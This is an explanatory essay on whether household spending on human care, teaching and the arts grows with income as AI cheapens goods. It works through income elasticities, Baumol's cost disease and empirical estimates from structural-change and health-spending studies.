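# Why demand for human care, teaching and the arts might grow as incomes rise, and whether AI can substitute for it

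## The argument and the economic terms it uses

As countries grow richer, people spend a growing share of their money on services, including health care, education and entertainment. Some economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to push this shift further. If machines make most goods cheap, they argue, households will spend more of their money on the services of nurses, teachers and performers, and employment in those jobs will grow. Others reply that AI will supply many of these services, or that households will spend the extra income on new machine-made products. Both sides use terms from the theory of consumer demand, most of which can be explained with a single household's budget.

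### A household whose income doubles

The average household in the United States spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Housing took 33.9% of that, food 13.0%, health care 7.9%, entertainment 5.0% and education 1.9%. Each of these percentages is a budget share, the fraction of total spending that goes to one kind of good or service. The shares cover only what households pay themselves. They exclude what employers and governments pay, which covers much of the health care and schooling that Americans use.

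If the household's income doubles while prices stay the same, it is unlikely to eat twice as much bread, but it may well choose a nursery with more staff or go to more concerts. The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by one percent and prices don't change. *The income elasticity of demand*, an open textbook from LibreTexts, gives the example of a person who buys 15% more magazines when their income rises by 10%, so the elasticity is 1.5.

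A good with an elasticity above one is a luxury, and a good with an elasticity between zero and one is a necessity. Economists call both normal goods, because people buy more of them as they get richer. A good with an elasticity below zero is an inferior good. Bus travel is often one, because people ride the bus less when they can afford a car. These definitions of "luxury" and "necessity" differ from the everyday ones. Care for a frail parent is a luxury if richer families spend a larger share of their budgets on it. Champagne is a necessity if people spend more on it as they get richer but it takes up a smaller share of their budgets.

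Suppose the household spends 20% of its budget, or $16,000, on some service, and its total spending doubles along with its income, to $160,000. How much it then spends on the service depends on the elasticity.

| Income elasticity | Spending on the service afterwards | Multiple of the old amount | Budget share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $26,000 | 1.62 | 16.2% |
| 1.0 | $32,000 | 2.00 | 20.0% |
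| 1.3 | $39,400 | 2.46 | 24.6% |

When income and the total budget double, spending on a category is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of its elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.3, spending rises to 2.46 times its original level rather than 2.3 times, because the elasticity applies to each successive one percent of extra income and the increases compound. Dividing that multiple by 2 gives the factor by which the category's share of the budget changes.

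Even in the top row, where the service is a necessity, the household spends 62% more on it than before. Higher spending alone therefore does not show that a service is a luxury; its share of the budget must rise while prices stay constant. Not everything can be a luxury at once, because budget shares add up to 100%. If a service with a fifth of the budget has an elasticity of 1.3, the elasticities of everything else must average 0.925. The service's elasticity must also fall eventually, because at a constant 1.3 the service would take up the entire budget once income had grown about 214-fold.

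Household data are a poor test of how demand responds to income, because households do not spend all of a raise and prices change at the same time. In the Bureau's figures for 2025, the richest fifth had 3.6 times the pre-tax income of the middle fifth but spent only 2.3 times as much, so a service can take a growing share of spending and a shrinking share of income. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, writing for the same agency, report that average income rose by 19% between 2021 and 2024, while the budget share of health care fell from 8.1% to 7.9% and that of entertainment from 5.3% to 4.6%. But consumer prices rose by about 16% over those years, so the average household was barely richer, and one can infer very little about elasticities from the change in shares.

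### When prices move as well

AI would change prices as well as incomes. Suppose the household still has $80,000, of which $16,000 goes on care, and AI halves the price of everything else it buys. Its old purchases now cost $48,000, which leaves $32,000 free. The household is richer although nobody has given it a raise, and whatever it changes for that reason is the income effect. The price effect is what it changes because relative prices have moved. An hour of care now costs as much as twice the quantity of other goods that it did before, which is a reason to buy fewer hours. Care may still take a larger share of the budget, simply because the rest has become so cheap. (Something similar drives the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described, in which services with slow productivity growth become relatively dearer as wages rise in the rest of the economy.)

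The outcome depends on how many more of the cheap goods the household has a use for. If it buys 1.5 times as many as before, it spends $48,000 on them and has $32,000 left for care, whose share rises from 20% to 40%. If it buys 2.25 times as many, it spends $72,000 on them and has $8,000 left for care, whose share falls to 10%.

Care and another good are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if it lowers that demand. Textbooks, including Macmillan's *Other Demand Elasticities*, distinguish the two by the sign of the cross-price elasticity, which measures how demand for one good responds to the price of another. The same invention can be either. A cheap AI tutor is a substitute for a human tutor if parents cancel the human's lessons, and a complement if it makes those lessons more useful and parents book more of them.

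### The four premises

Two essays from early 2026 state the optimistic view at length. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that cheap machine production will move spending and employment toward what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of the value of the product. Imas is an economist at Google DeepMind, and his essay reached a wide audience when Fortune (2026) covered it in April. Adam Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, had made a related case in February, in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. The argument they share has four premises:

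1. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their budgets on care, teaching and the arts.
2. That spending pays for human work.
3. The people who want these services will have the money to buy them, or governments will pay.
4. Machines will not replace the people who provide them.

Only a luxury satisfies the first premise, and Ozimek does not quite say that human service is a luxury. He calls the human touch a "normal good" and adds that empirical evidence is hard to come by. As the table shows, a normal good's share of the budget can fall by a fifth when income doubles. Imas makes the stronger claim that human service is a luxury. He points out that the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates,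 and evidence* (2025) also treats health care as a luxury, stating that richer households do not necessarily want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care, with an elasticity above one.

Not all the money spent on a service goes to workers, so the argument has to establish its second premise separately. A hospital bill, for example, also pays for drugs, scanners and the building. Philip Trammell, the economist who has set out the long-run doubts most fully, notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, while wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. This means that only about half of the sector's income goes to the people who work in it, even though it is often considered the most human of industries.

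Imas has described elsewhere how the third premise could fail. If AI displaces most workers, the owners of capital may already have all they want, while the people who want to buy more have no wages to spend. He now thinks this less likely, because the desire for things that others cannot have is hard to satisfy. Ozimek relies on redistribution. He argues that growth from AI would make it affordable, so spreading income around is "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge", and that a wage subsidy could raise both pay and the number of jobs. He may be right, but the forecast would still fail if politics prevented redistribution, because families without money could not hire carers. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven possible remedies. Imas also limits his argument to rich countries, and is more worried about poorer ones that depend on producing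 commodities for export.

The fourth premise can hold for two different reasons. Machines may be unable to do the work, or customers may want a person even where a machine does it well. Ozimek's evidence concerns the second. The player piano dates from 1895, and bars and hotels still hire pianists. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the Economic Innovation Group podcast that accompanied his essay, the host Cardiff Garcia introduces the subject as what AI "cannot do, by definition". A machine cannot, by definition, give a human performance, but customers may still accept a machine's performance instead. Ozimek himself mentions the musicians who accompanied silent films. Recorded sound put them out of work because audiences accepted it in place of live music.

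### Three conclusions that people confuse

If all four premises hold, it could follow that people will spend more on a given service, that more people will work in it, or that the labor share of the whole economy will stay high. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital. Spending on a service can rise even if employment in it does not and the labor share does not stay high.

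Higher spending on a service does not necessarily create many more jobs. If the household spends 2.46 times as much on a service whose hourly price has doubled, it buys only 23% more hours. If software also lets each worker serve more clients, employment may not grow at all.

More jobs in one sector also don't protect the labor share of the whole economy. In a hypothetical economy, human services make up 20% of income and pay 70% of it to workers, while all other industries pay workers 57.5% of theirs, so the overall labor share is 60%. AI then transforms the other industries until only 20% of their income goes to workers, and human services grow to 30% of the economy. The overall labor share falls to 35%, even though human services still pay 70% of their income to workers.

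A falling labor share need not make workers poorer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60% to 45.2%, but GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that 45.2% of the larger economy is almost exactly as much money as 60% of the smaller one, so workers as a group would earn about the same. Yet unemployment in the same scenario reaches nearly 12%, and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The government would have to transfer about 9% of GDP to bring the pay of cognitive occupations back to where it would have been. Total pay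 can therefore hold steady while many people cannot afford a private tutor or lose their jobs as tutors.

Some of the disagreement disappears once the conclusions are separated. Imas defends the first two but explicitly does not defend a strong version of the third. He writes that the labor share "may well shrink", though not to zero. Ozimek writes about jobs. A recent variant by the economist Diane Coyle, *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), is mostly about shares of output. Electricity generation is only about 2% of UK GDP and printing 0.5%, although the modern economy depends on both. Coyle expects AI's share of output to shrink in the same way while value shifts to human relationships. Trammell writes about the long-run labor share, which he thinks will probably approach zero, but he leaves open whether wages will rise in absolute terms.

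Trammell and Imas still disagree about what "richer" means. Trammell accepts that labor is a luxury at any given moment: the more money people have, the larger the share they spend on things that take a lot of human work. But an income elasticity holds constant both prices and the list of things for sale, and AI would lengthen that list. For the household with $80,000, getting a second $80,000 today is different from getting it decades from now, when shops would be full of things that nobody has yet invented. In a comment beneath Imas's essay, a reader who is evidently Trammell accuses Imas of switching between these two meanings. The commenter argues that nobody could have predicted how an American with $40,000 divides a budget in 2026 by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. Imas had already argued in the essay that people did move their spending toward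 different kinds of goods as they got richer over the long history of economic growth, and that craftsmen lost out to factories when most households were still too poor to pay extra for the human element.

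## Why services take a growing share of spending

Goods fell from 60% of American consumer spending in 1946 to 34% in 2011, and services made up the rest, as Timo Boppart shows in *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model* (2013). Economists attribute the shift to a price effect and an income effect. Services became more expensive relative to goods, and people did not cut back on them enough to offset the higher price. Americans also became richer and wanted more services. The price effect depends on services lagging behind goods in productivity. AI might end that lag, but the income effect would continue.

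### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, Baumol and his fellow economist William Bowen studied why the costs of theatres and orchestras kept rising faster than their earnings. Economists usually explain the reason using a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet now as they did in Beethoven's lifetime, while output per hour in industry has multiplied and wages have risen with it. An ensemble has to roughly match those wages or its players will find other work, so a concert becomes more expensive even if nobody wastes any money.

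Baumol turned this into a general model in 1967. His example is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform however the players organise it. But he called the contrast with industry "a matter of degree", because jet aircraft, for instance, had raised the hourly output of professors who travel for work. A reviewer of Baumol and Bowen's 1966 book, *Performing Arts*, noted that the analysis applies just as well to live teaching.

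Suppose an economy has 100 hours of work to divide between goods and care. An hour produces one unit of either, and people want exactly one unit of care with each unit of goods, so they work 50 hours on each and get 50 units of each. Then productivity in goods rises fourfold. If nobody changed jobs, there would be 200 units of goods but only 50 of care, so people move into care until the quantities match again, at 80 hours of care and 20 of goods, which produce 80 units of each.

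People now have 60% more goods and 60% more care. But care takes 80% of working hours, up from 50%, and because an hour of work earns the same in either industry, care also takes 80% of spending. A unit of care used to cost as much as one unit of goods and now costs as much as four.

The name "Baumol's disease" is slightly misleading, because the average hourly wage still buys an hour of care and now buys four times as many goods. People lose out if their pay falls behind the average. If someone's hourly wage buys only twice as many goods as before, it now buys only half an hour of care. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review of research on the model, discusses poorer households that can no longer afford some personal services.

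A second fourfold rise in factory productivity would increase consumption by only 18%, much less than the first, and care would take 94 of the 100 hours. Unless care also became more productive, the 100 hours could provide at most 100 units of it, so growth would slow toward zero however productive the factories became.

These results depend on people wanting care and goods in fixed proportions. Buyers generally switch toward whatever gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do so, as the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when their relative price changes by one percent. It is zero in the example. The table shows the effect of the same fourfold rise in goods productivity at other elasticities, for people whose tastes do not change as they get richer.

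| Elasticity of substitution | Units of care | Units of goods | Care's share of spending and of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 133 | 67% |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 320 | 20% |

Care takes a growing share of spending only if the elasticity of substitution between care and goods is below one. If it is above one, people replace care with cheaper goods and the care industry shrinks, much as cinema musicians lost their work to recorded sound. Estimates for goods and services as broad groups are consistently below one, so Baumol's mechanism should raise the share of spending that goes to services overall. It may not raise the share of a particular service that has a close machine-made substitute.

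Prices cannot be the whole explanation. At an elasticity of 0.5, care takes a larger share of spending, but people consume only half as much care per unit of goods as before. Boppart points out, however, that Americans bought more services relative to goods, in real quantities, even as services became relatively more expensive. A price effect with a constant elasticity cannot produce this, so something else must have raised the demand for services.

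### Modelling the income effect

The obvious candidate is nonhomothetic preferences, meaning that budget shares change as people get richer, even at constant prices. Older models produced them with a subsistence requirement. Suppose a household must first spend $5,000 on food, then spends 10% of the rest on more food and 90% on other things. With $10,000 it spends 55% of its budget on food, and with $20,000 only 32.5%. But if its budget doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, the food share falls only from 14.5% to 12.25%. The shares change only because of the $5,000, which matters less as the household gets richer.

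Economists call these Stone-Geary preferences. Their mathematical form makes the income effect fade as incomes rise, so a researcher who uses them to study a rich country will find little income effect and have to explain the rise of services in some other way. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) fitted such a model to 39 countries and found that the subsistence terms never exceeded 0.1% of total spending in the United States.

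Comin and his co-authors therefore proposed a different formula, in which the income effect does not fade. For services (s) and manufactured goods (m) it is:

log(ωₛ/ωₘ) = (1 − σ) · log(pₛ/pₘ) + (1 − σ)(εₛ − εₘ) · log C + constant

- ωₛ and ωₘ are the budget shares of services and manufactured goods, so the left-hand side measures how much people spend on one relative to the other.
- pₛ and pₘ are their prices.
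- σ is the elasticity of substitution from the table above.
- C is real consumption, an index of how well off a household is once prices are taken into account.
- εₛ and εₘ determine how strongly demand for each rises with C. Only their relative size matters, so the researchers set εₘ to 1.
- The constant covers lasting differences in taste between households or countries.

The term with prices is the price effect and the term with C is the income effect. Data on US households give a σ of about 0.26 and an εₛ of about 1.65. With these values, each doubling of C at constant prices raises spending on services relative to manufactured goods by 40%, however high C already is. If C stays constant but services become 10% more expensive relative to manufactured goods, relative spending on them rises by about 7%, although people buy slightly fewer of them relative to goods.

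In the model, services become less of a luxury as countries get richer. As long as σ is below one, a good is a luxury only if its ε is higher than the average of everything in the budget. As services fill the budget, that average rises toward their own ε, and their income elasticity falls toward one. Comin and colleagues calculate that in 2000 this elasticity was 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands. (Manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania, at 1.15, and a necessity in the Netherlands, at 0.95.) With an elasticity of 1.04, a doubling of total spending would raise a 70% share for services to about 72%. In an already rich country, most further change in the pattern of spending would have to come from shifts among services.

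### How much each effect explains

Comin and colleagues estimated the formula on three sets of data. Surveys of US households from 1999 to 2010 gave average income elasticities of 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. The estimates were similar for households above and below the median income, which supports the claim that the income effect does not fade, at least over the range of incomes in America today. Indian households, surveyed between 2007 and 2012, spent 52% of their budgets on food, against 12% in the American sample. Without reliable Indian prices, the researchers could estimate only the relative sizes of the gaps between the sectors' elasticities. The gap between services and manufacturing was 0.78 times the gap between manufacturing and food. The same method gave 0.80 for the United States.

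The third dataset covers employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries since 1947, averaging 42 years per country. It gave a much weaker income effect than the household surveys, with an εₛ of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.60).

The researchers used these country data to calculate how much of the predicted shifts in employment within countries each effect could produce alone. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, income produced 98% and prices 2%. For services relative to manufacturing, income produced 84% and prices 27%, which add up to more than 100% because incomes and prices did not move independently. The 2020 draft attributes "over 73%" to income effects, which is 100% minus the 27% for prices. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, prices alone produced 36%.

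Imas writes that income effects account for over 75% of the observed patterns, but other versions of the study give different figures. The abstract of the published article, by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), attributes "the bulk" of the shift within countries to income effects without giving a percentage. An abstract by Comin and colleagues on Lashkari's website gives "over 80%". The draft's 73% also applies to the shifts that the model predicts, and for services relative to manufacturing, those predictions have only 57% of the variance of the actual data. Imas's number is therefore in the right range for this study but more precise than the evidence allows.

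Boppart reached a different result for the United States, describing the income and price effects in the published article as "of roughly equal importance" (Boppart, 2014). After the Second World War, the budget share of goods fell by 1.0% a year. Goods became 1.6% cheaper relative to services each year, while spending per person, measured in services, grew by 1.6% a year. To isolate the income effect, Boppart compared richer and poorer households in the same quarter and found that a household with 1% more to spend has a goods share about 0.22% lower. This is too weak to explain the whole decline, so Boppart attributed the rest to prices. By this calculation, the income effect accounted for 56% of the shift in 1946 and 47% in 2011. Its contribution fell because cheaper goods also make people richer, and this gain shrank as goods took up less of the budget.

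Comin and colleagues found that their result differs from Boppart's partly because Boppart studied one country and merged food with manufactured goods. But when they did the same with their own method, prices still explained only 26%, so most of the disagreement must have another source. They trace much of it to the formula for demand. Theirs keeps the elasticity of substitution constant, while Boppart's lets it change as people get richer. When they applied both formulas to data they had created for a set of imaginary countries, prices explained four times as much of the variation with Boppart's formula as with theirs.

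The researchers built the artificial data with their own formula, so the exercise shows that the choice matters but not that theirs is right. Their formula fits the 39 countries better, accounting for 29% of the variation within countries, against 13% for Boppart's. However, they say that Boppart's does worse mainly because it assumes that food and manufactured goods respond to income in the same way, and that it tracks services fairly well. A weakness of Boppart's method is that it treats whatever the household comparison leaves unexplained as the price effect, which would therefore include any other trend that favoured services. For the United States, the income effect probably explains at least about half of the shift and possibly much more.

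### Whether this applies to care, teaching and the arts

Imas uses these results to predict growth in the relational sector, but most of what economists count as services falls outside that sector. In the US household data, the main categories are housing, utilities, health, restaurant meals, television subscriptions and other entertainment fees. When Comin and colleagues separated out housing and utilities, demand for these rose with income at least as strongly as demand for other services. A family that moves to a bigger house counts as spending more on services, though it is mostly paying for a building and land.

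The country data allow a finer breakdown. The table gives the ε of each industry, again with manufacturing set to 1.

| Industry | All countries | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 2.17 | 2.36 |
| Trade, hotels and restaurants | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Public utilities | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| Transport, storage and communications | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Community, social and personal services | 1.18 | 0.85 |
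| Construction | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Mining | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Agriculture | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Finance and real estate have by far the strongest income effect. Most care and teaching are not included. The source of the industry data, GGDC's *10-Sector Database, 2014 release* (2014), groups education, health and social work with public administration as "government services", and Comin and colleagues left that group out because a third of the observations were missing. In many countries taxes pay for most of this work, so a model of what households choose to buy would fit it badly anyway.

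The study groups the arts with hairdressers, laundries and domestic staff under community, social and personal services. In the OECD countries, this group's ε is 0.85, which is below that of manufacturing and well below those of the industries that dominate a rich economy. In the model, that makes the group a necessity. This is the study's closest thing to a direct test of Imas's prediction, and the result does not support it, though the group is too mixed for the result to refute it.

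Industry data are also limited because much of the service sector does not serve households. If a manufacturer turns its accounting office into a separate firm, the service sector grows even though nobody has bought anything new. In *Whose Households?*, Gan (2026) traced services through the supply chains of 76 economies to their final buyers, leaving out education, health and public administration. In the median economy, domestic households supported 55% of the value of these services in 1995 and 50% in 2018. Their share fell in 50 of the 65 economies where the service sector had grown. Gan attributes most of that growth to changes in how firms produce things and in what investors and foreign customers buy.

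But Gan also finds that the service content of what households buy rises with income, and rises faster than the size of the service sector does. Household surveys therefore show a stronger income effect than the growth of the service sector does, and are better evidence for the optimists' first premise.

*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, by Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, offers some evidence that rising incomes shifted US demand toward high-skill and low-skill occupations between 1980 and 2016. The shift explains 42% of the increase in the relative wages of high-skill workers and 210% of the increase for low-skill workers, so other forces were holding low-skill wages down. These groups include consultants and cleaners as well as doctors and care assistants, so the result is not specific to care, teaching or the arts. A commenter on Imas's essay, apparently Trammell, accepts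 that rising incomes drive much of structural change but doubts that they will keep favouring labour-intensive services in the long run.

### If AI makes services more productive too

If productivity rises fourfold in care as well as in goods, the 100 hours produce 200 units of each. A unit of care still costs the same as a unit of goods, and care still takes 50% of hours and spending. Baumol's mechanism does not operate in this case because it requires one industry's productivity to lag behind. If productivity rose fourfold in care alone, goods would become the lagging industry and take 80% of working hours.

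The income effect would remain even if productivity grew equally fast in both sectors. In Boppart's model, relative prices then stay constant and income drives all of the structural change. Comin and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which productivity grew by 1.1% a year in every sector, so only the income effect could move workers between sectors.

If care responds to income as services in general do, and goods respond as manufactured goods do, the formula can be used to estimate how care's share of spending would change after a fourfold rise in productivity everywhere. The share would rise from 50% to 62% with the estimates from US households, but only to 52% with those from the 39 countries. In the earlier example with fixed proportions, in which only goods became more productive, it rose to 80%. The remaining income effect could therefore be substantial or barely noticeable,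 depending on which estimates are right.

Even the 62% figure depends on people still doing the work. They would then deliver almost five times as much care in 24% more hours. If AI systems deliver the extra care, spending on care can rise while working hours fall.

Imas argues that the relational sector would grow even if automation advanced at similar rates across all sectors, provided that households want to spend a larger share of their money on it as they get richer. Baumol's mechanism would also still apply wherever customers insist on a person. An hour of a nurse's company would still take an hour of a nurse's time, even though a machine might talk with a patient for any number of hours. The relative price of that hour with a nurse would keep rising, and whether its share of spending also rose would depend on how readily patients accepted the machine.

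These elasticities may not be permanent. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, studied cotton, steel and cars, where employment grew for decades alongside rapid automation and then fell. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen estimates that a 1% fall in the price of cloth raised demand by 2.13% in 1810 but by only 0.02% in 1995, when people had about as much cloth as they could use. If demand for care today resembles demand for cloth in 1810, AI that makes carers more productive would at first increase their employment, then begin to reduce it once most people had all the care they wanted.

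## How strongly spending on health, education and the arts rises with income

Demand for services as a whole rises faster than income, but the optimists' first premise is about care, teaching and the arts, and demand for these responds to income in very different ways. In US household surveys, spending on education, childcare and admission tickets appears to rise faster than income, while spending on health care appears to rise more slowly. Yet health care is by far the largest of these services, and its share of the American economy has more than tripled since 1960. Economists disagree about how much of that growth came from rising incomes.

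### Why a longer life might be a luxury

Hall and Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that as people get richer, they should want to spend a growing share of their money on staying alive. A third car adds little to the life of someone who already has two, but an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy what they have.

In the simplest version of their model, lifetime utility is the number of years a person expects to live multiplied by the utility of each year, which is:

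u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

- c is a year's consumption of everything except health care.
- γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Hall and Jones mostly set it to 2, which turns the second term into −1/c. Each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar is then worth a quarter of what it was before.
- b is a constant that sets how much a person values being alive, compared with having more goods. It matters because the model counts death as zero.

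When γ is above one, the utility of a year can approach b but never exceed it, however much a person consumes. The money value of one more year of life is the utility of a year divided by the utility of one more dollar. The table calculates it for γ = 2 and b = 4, with consumption in units of $50,000. (These values are for illustration. Hall and Jones use different units, in which b is 26.)

| Consumption per year | Utility of a year | Value of one more year | Value in years of consumption |
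|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3.00 | $150,000 | 3 |
| $100,000 | 3.50 | $700,000 | 7 |
| $200,000 | 3.75 | $3,000,000 | 15 |

Raising a person's income from $100,000 to $200,000 makes each year of life only 7% better, but the person would pay more than four times as much for an extra year, because the dollars they give up matter much less to them. Hall and Jones cite some evidence for this from two studies, in which the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death grew roughly twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of 2.

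Whether the health share should rise also depends on what medicine can achieve. If s is the share of resources that goes to health, the best split satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = (elasticity of health with respect to health spending) / (elasticity of utility with respect to consumption)

The denominator falls as people get richer, which raises the share, but the numerator also falls if additional treatment achieves less and less. Hall and Jones estimate that a 1% increase in health inputs improves their measure of health by 0.25% to 0.40% among the very young and the middle-aged, but only 0.04% among the oldest. They estimate that in 2000, one more year of life cost about $39,000 at age 50 and $379,000 for people in their early nineties.

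With γ at 2 and incomes growing at their historical rate, the value of extra consumption falls fast enough that the best health share rises. By 2050 it exceeds 30% in most versions of the model, with a range of 23% to 45% across all versions. If γ is barely above one, the best share falls over time, so the prediction depends heavily on γ, which economists infer from other behaviour, such as saving and investing.

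Actual US health spending was 18.0% of GDP in 2024, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. TechTarget (2026) reports that the agency's actuaries estimate 18.4% for 2025. An earlier official projection had the share rising from 17.6% in 2023 to 20.3% in 2033, or 0.27 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach about 25% in 2050. These figures are only loosely comparable with Hall and Jones's, because Hall and Jones calculate what a society should spend, not what it will, and do so as a share of consumption plus government purchases, which come to less than GDP.

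Even if they are right, the luxury good in their model is survival. A pill that prevents heart attacks counts as much as a nurse who treats them, so the model predicts that demand for health will rise with income, but not that demand for human care will.

### Evidence from oil booms

Hall and Jones ended their paper by asking for better evidence on how spending responds to income. Simple comparisons of income and health spending mislead because income and health affect each other. For example, serious illness raises a family's medical bills and lowers its earnings.

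In *Income and Health Spending*, Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013) studied income changes that had little to do with health. Swings in the world oil price between 1970 and 1990 changed incomes much more in the parts of the southern United States with large oil reserves. The researchers divided the region into 99 groups of counties and measured how much more incomes and hospital spending rose in the oil-rich groups than in the others when the price went up.

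Their main estimate of the income elasticity is 0.72, and the top of the 95% confidence interval is 1.13. They adjusted for age because oil booms attracted newcomers, most of them under 55, who use hospitals less than older people do. The elasticity is 0.80 without a population adjustment and 0.67 with a simple adjustment per person. For whole states it is 0.55.

Real income per person in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2005. At an income elasticity of 0.72, that growth alone would have reduced health care's share of GDP from 5% to about 4%, but the share rose to 16%. Even an elasticity of 1.13 would explain only half a percentage point of the 11-point rise.

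In the same study, hospital payrolls grew almost in proportion to local income, with an elasticity of 0.93, but the researchers found no increase in the number of hospital employees or in admissions. Hospitals did employ a larger proportion of registered nurses, who have more training than licensed practical nurses. Richer areas seem to have spent the extra money on better-qualified or better-paid staff rather than on more staff, so higher spending may not create more jobs.

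Hospitals account for less than a third of US health spending today, but the researchers checked other data and found no sign that the rest responds more strongly to income. They also warn that their estimate reflects American insurance and policy, so it does not directly test whether people would treat health as a luxury if they paid for it themselves.

### Why households, regions and countries give different answers

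Household studies that hold insurance constant usually find income elasticities of about 0.2 to 0.4. Comparisons between countries, and within one country over time, tend to give figures above one. The oil study falls in between. These estimates could all be correct, because broader comparisons include responses that narrower ones leave out.

Insured households pay little of the cost of their own treatment. Out-of-pocket payments covered only 11% of US health spending in 2024, according to CMS. Rich and poor patients with the same insurance have access to the same scanner in the same hospital, and a raise for one patient doesn't change what the hospital offers. But household studies don't all agree. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a study of older Americans whose pensions differed because of a quirk in Social Security rules, which found an income elasticity above one for spending on prescription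 drugs. A RAND Corporation experiment found no significant effect of extra income on health spending, but it gave families only a single payment of at most $250.

When a whole region gets richer, its hospitals can hire better staff and buy better equipment. If the household and regional estimates are both right, these local responses add roughly 0.3 to 0.5 to the income elasticity of health spending. A whole country can also expand public insurance or develop new treatments. Those responses may be large, but researchers cannot use a national trend to separate them from changes that happened to coincide with rising incomes.

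The main dispute is over the role of new treatments. Most health economists regard them as a major cause of higher spending. Hall and Jones reply that this does not explain why the treatments were developed, and argue that rich societies develop expensive treatments because they value life more. They point out that health's share of spending has risen in virtually every advanced country, however it pays for care.

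Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that if income were driving medical innovation, areas that got richer should also have adopted new technology faster. They found no increase in the number of technologies that local hospitals used. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it is not conclusive. The estimates for particular technologies, such as open-heart surgery, are too imprecise to rule out much, and data on local adoption can't show whether rising incomes lead to the invention of new treatments. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that the spread of insurance may have been more important than income, because it guaranteed that someone would pay for new treatments.

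Differences between rich countries suggest that institutions also affect health spending. The United States spends far more per person on health than Switzerland or Germany, according to TechTarget. Differences in income alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The share of American GDP spent on health also stopped rising steadily with income. Official figures from the time put it at 18% in 2009, about the same as in 2024, although the recession had pushed up the 2009 share by lowering GDP.

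Ageing has a fairly small effect on health spending. Americans aged 65 and over made up 17% of the population in 2020, and health spending on them averaged $22,356 each, compared with $9,154 for working-age adults and $4,217 for children. If the older group grew to 22% of the population and spending at each age stayed the same, average spending per person would rise by about 7%. With GDP per person unchanged, health spending would rise from 18% of GDP to a little over 19%.

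Health spending rose by 7.2% in 2024, mainly because patients received more care or more intensive care, not because prices rose, according to the California Health Care Foundation's *National Health Spending Almanac* (2026). The American Hospital Association cites a government forecast that health care prices will rise by only about 2.5% a year through 2026. So Americans are getting more care as well as paying more for it, though this does not show that higher incomes are the reason.

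If AI makes entire countries richer, the national elasticity is the relevant one, and it is also the hardest to measure.

### What richer households spend more on

Families pay for more of their own entertainment and childcare than of their health care, so household surveys are a better guide to demand for the first two. *Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality?* (Aguiar and Bils, 2015) used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to estimate Engel curves, which relate a household's spending on one category to its total budget. Education, childcare and entertainment admissions were luxuries, and food eaten at home was a clear necessity. Comin and colleagues found a similar gap between services and goods in surveys from India, a much poorer country, but did not estimate teaching, care and the arts separately.

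One can roughly repeat this comparison with newer figures. Meyers and colleagues report how much each income group's spending changed in 2024, in both dollars and percent, so one can estimate how much each group spent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the totals.

| Spending in 2024 | Poorest fifth | Middle fifth | Richest fifth | Elasticity, middle to richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | $35,000 | $66,900 | $150,300 | – |
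| Health care | $3,400 | $5,800 | $10,000 | 0.7 |
| Entertainment | $1,300 | $2,750 | $7,700 | 1.3 |
| Education | $830 | $750 | $4,500 | 2.2 |

The last column compares each category with total spending. The richest fifth spent 2.2 times as much as the middle fifth overall and 2.8 times as much on entertainment, which implies an elasticity of 1.3.

The elasticities are lower when measured against income instead of total spending, because the richest fifth save a much larger share of what they earn. They fall to about 0.4 for health care, 0.8 for entertainment and 1.4 for education, so only education remains a luxury. Economists usually prefer total spending, because a single year's income may be unusually high or low and people tend to spend according to what they expect to earn over many years. But if AI's gains go to people who save most of what they receive, the income-based figures may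 be the better guide to how demand will grow.

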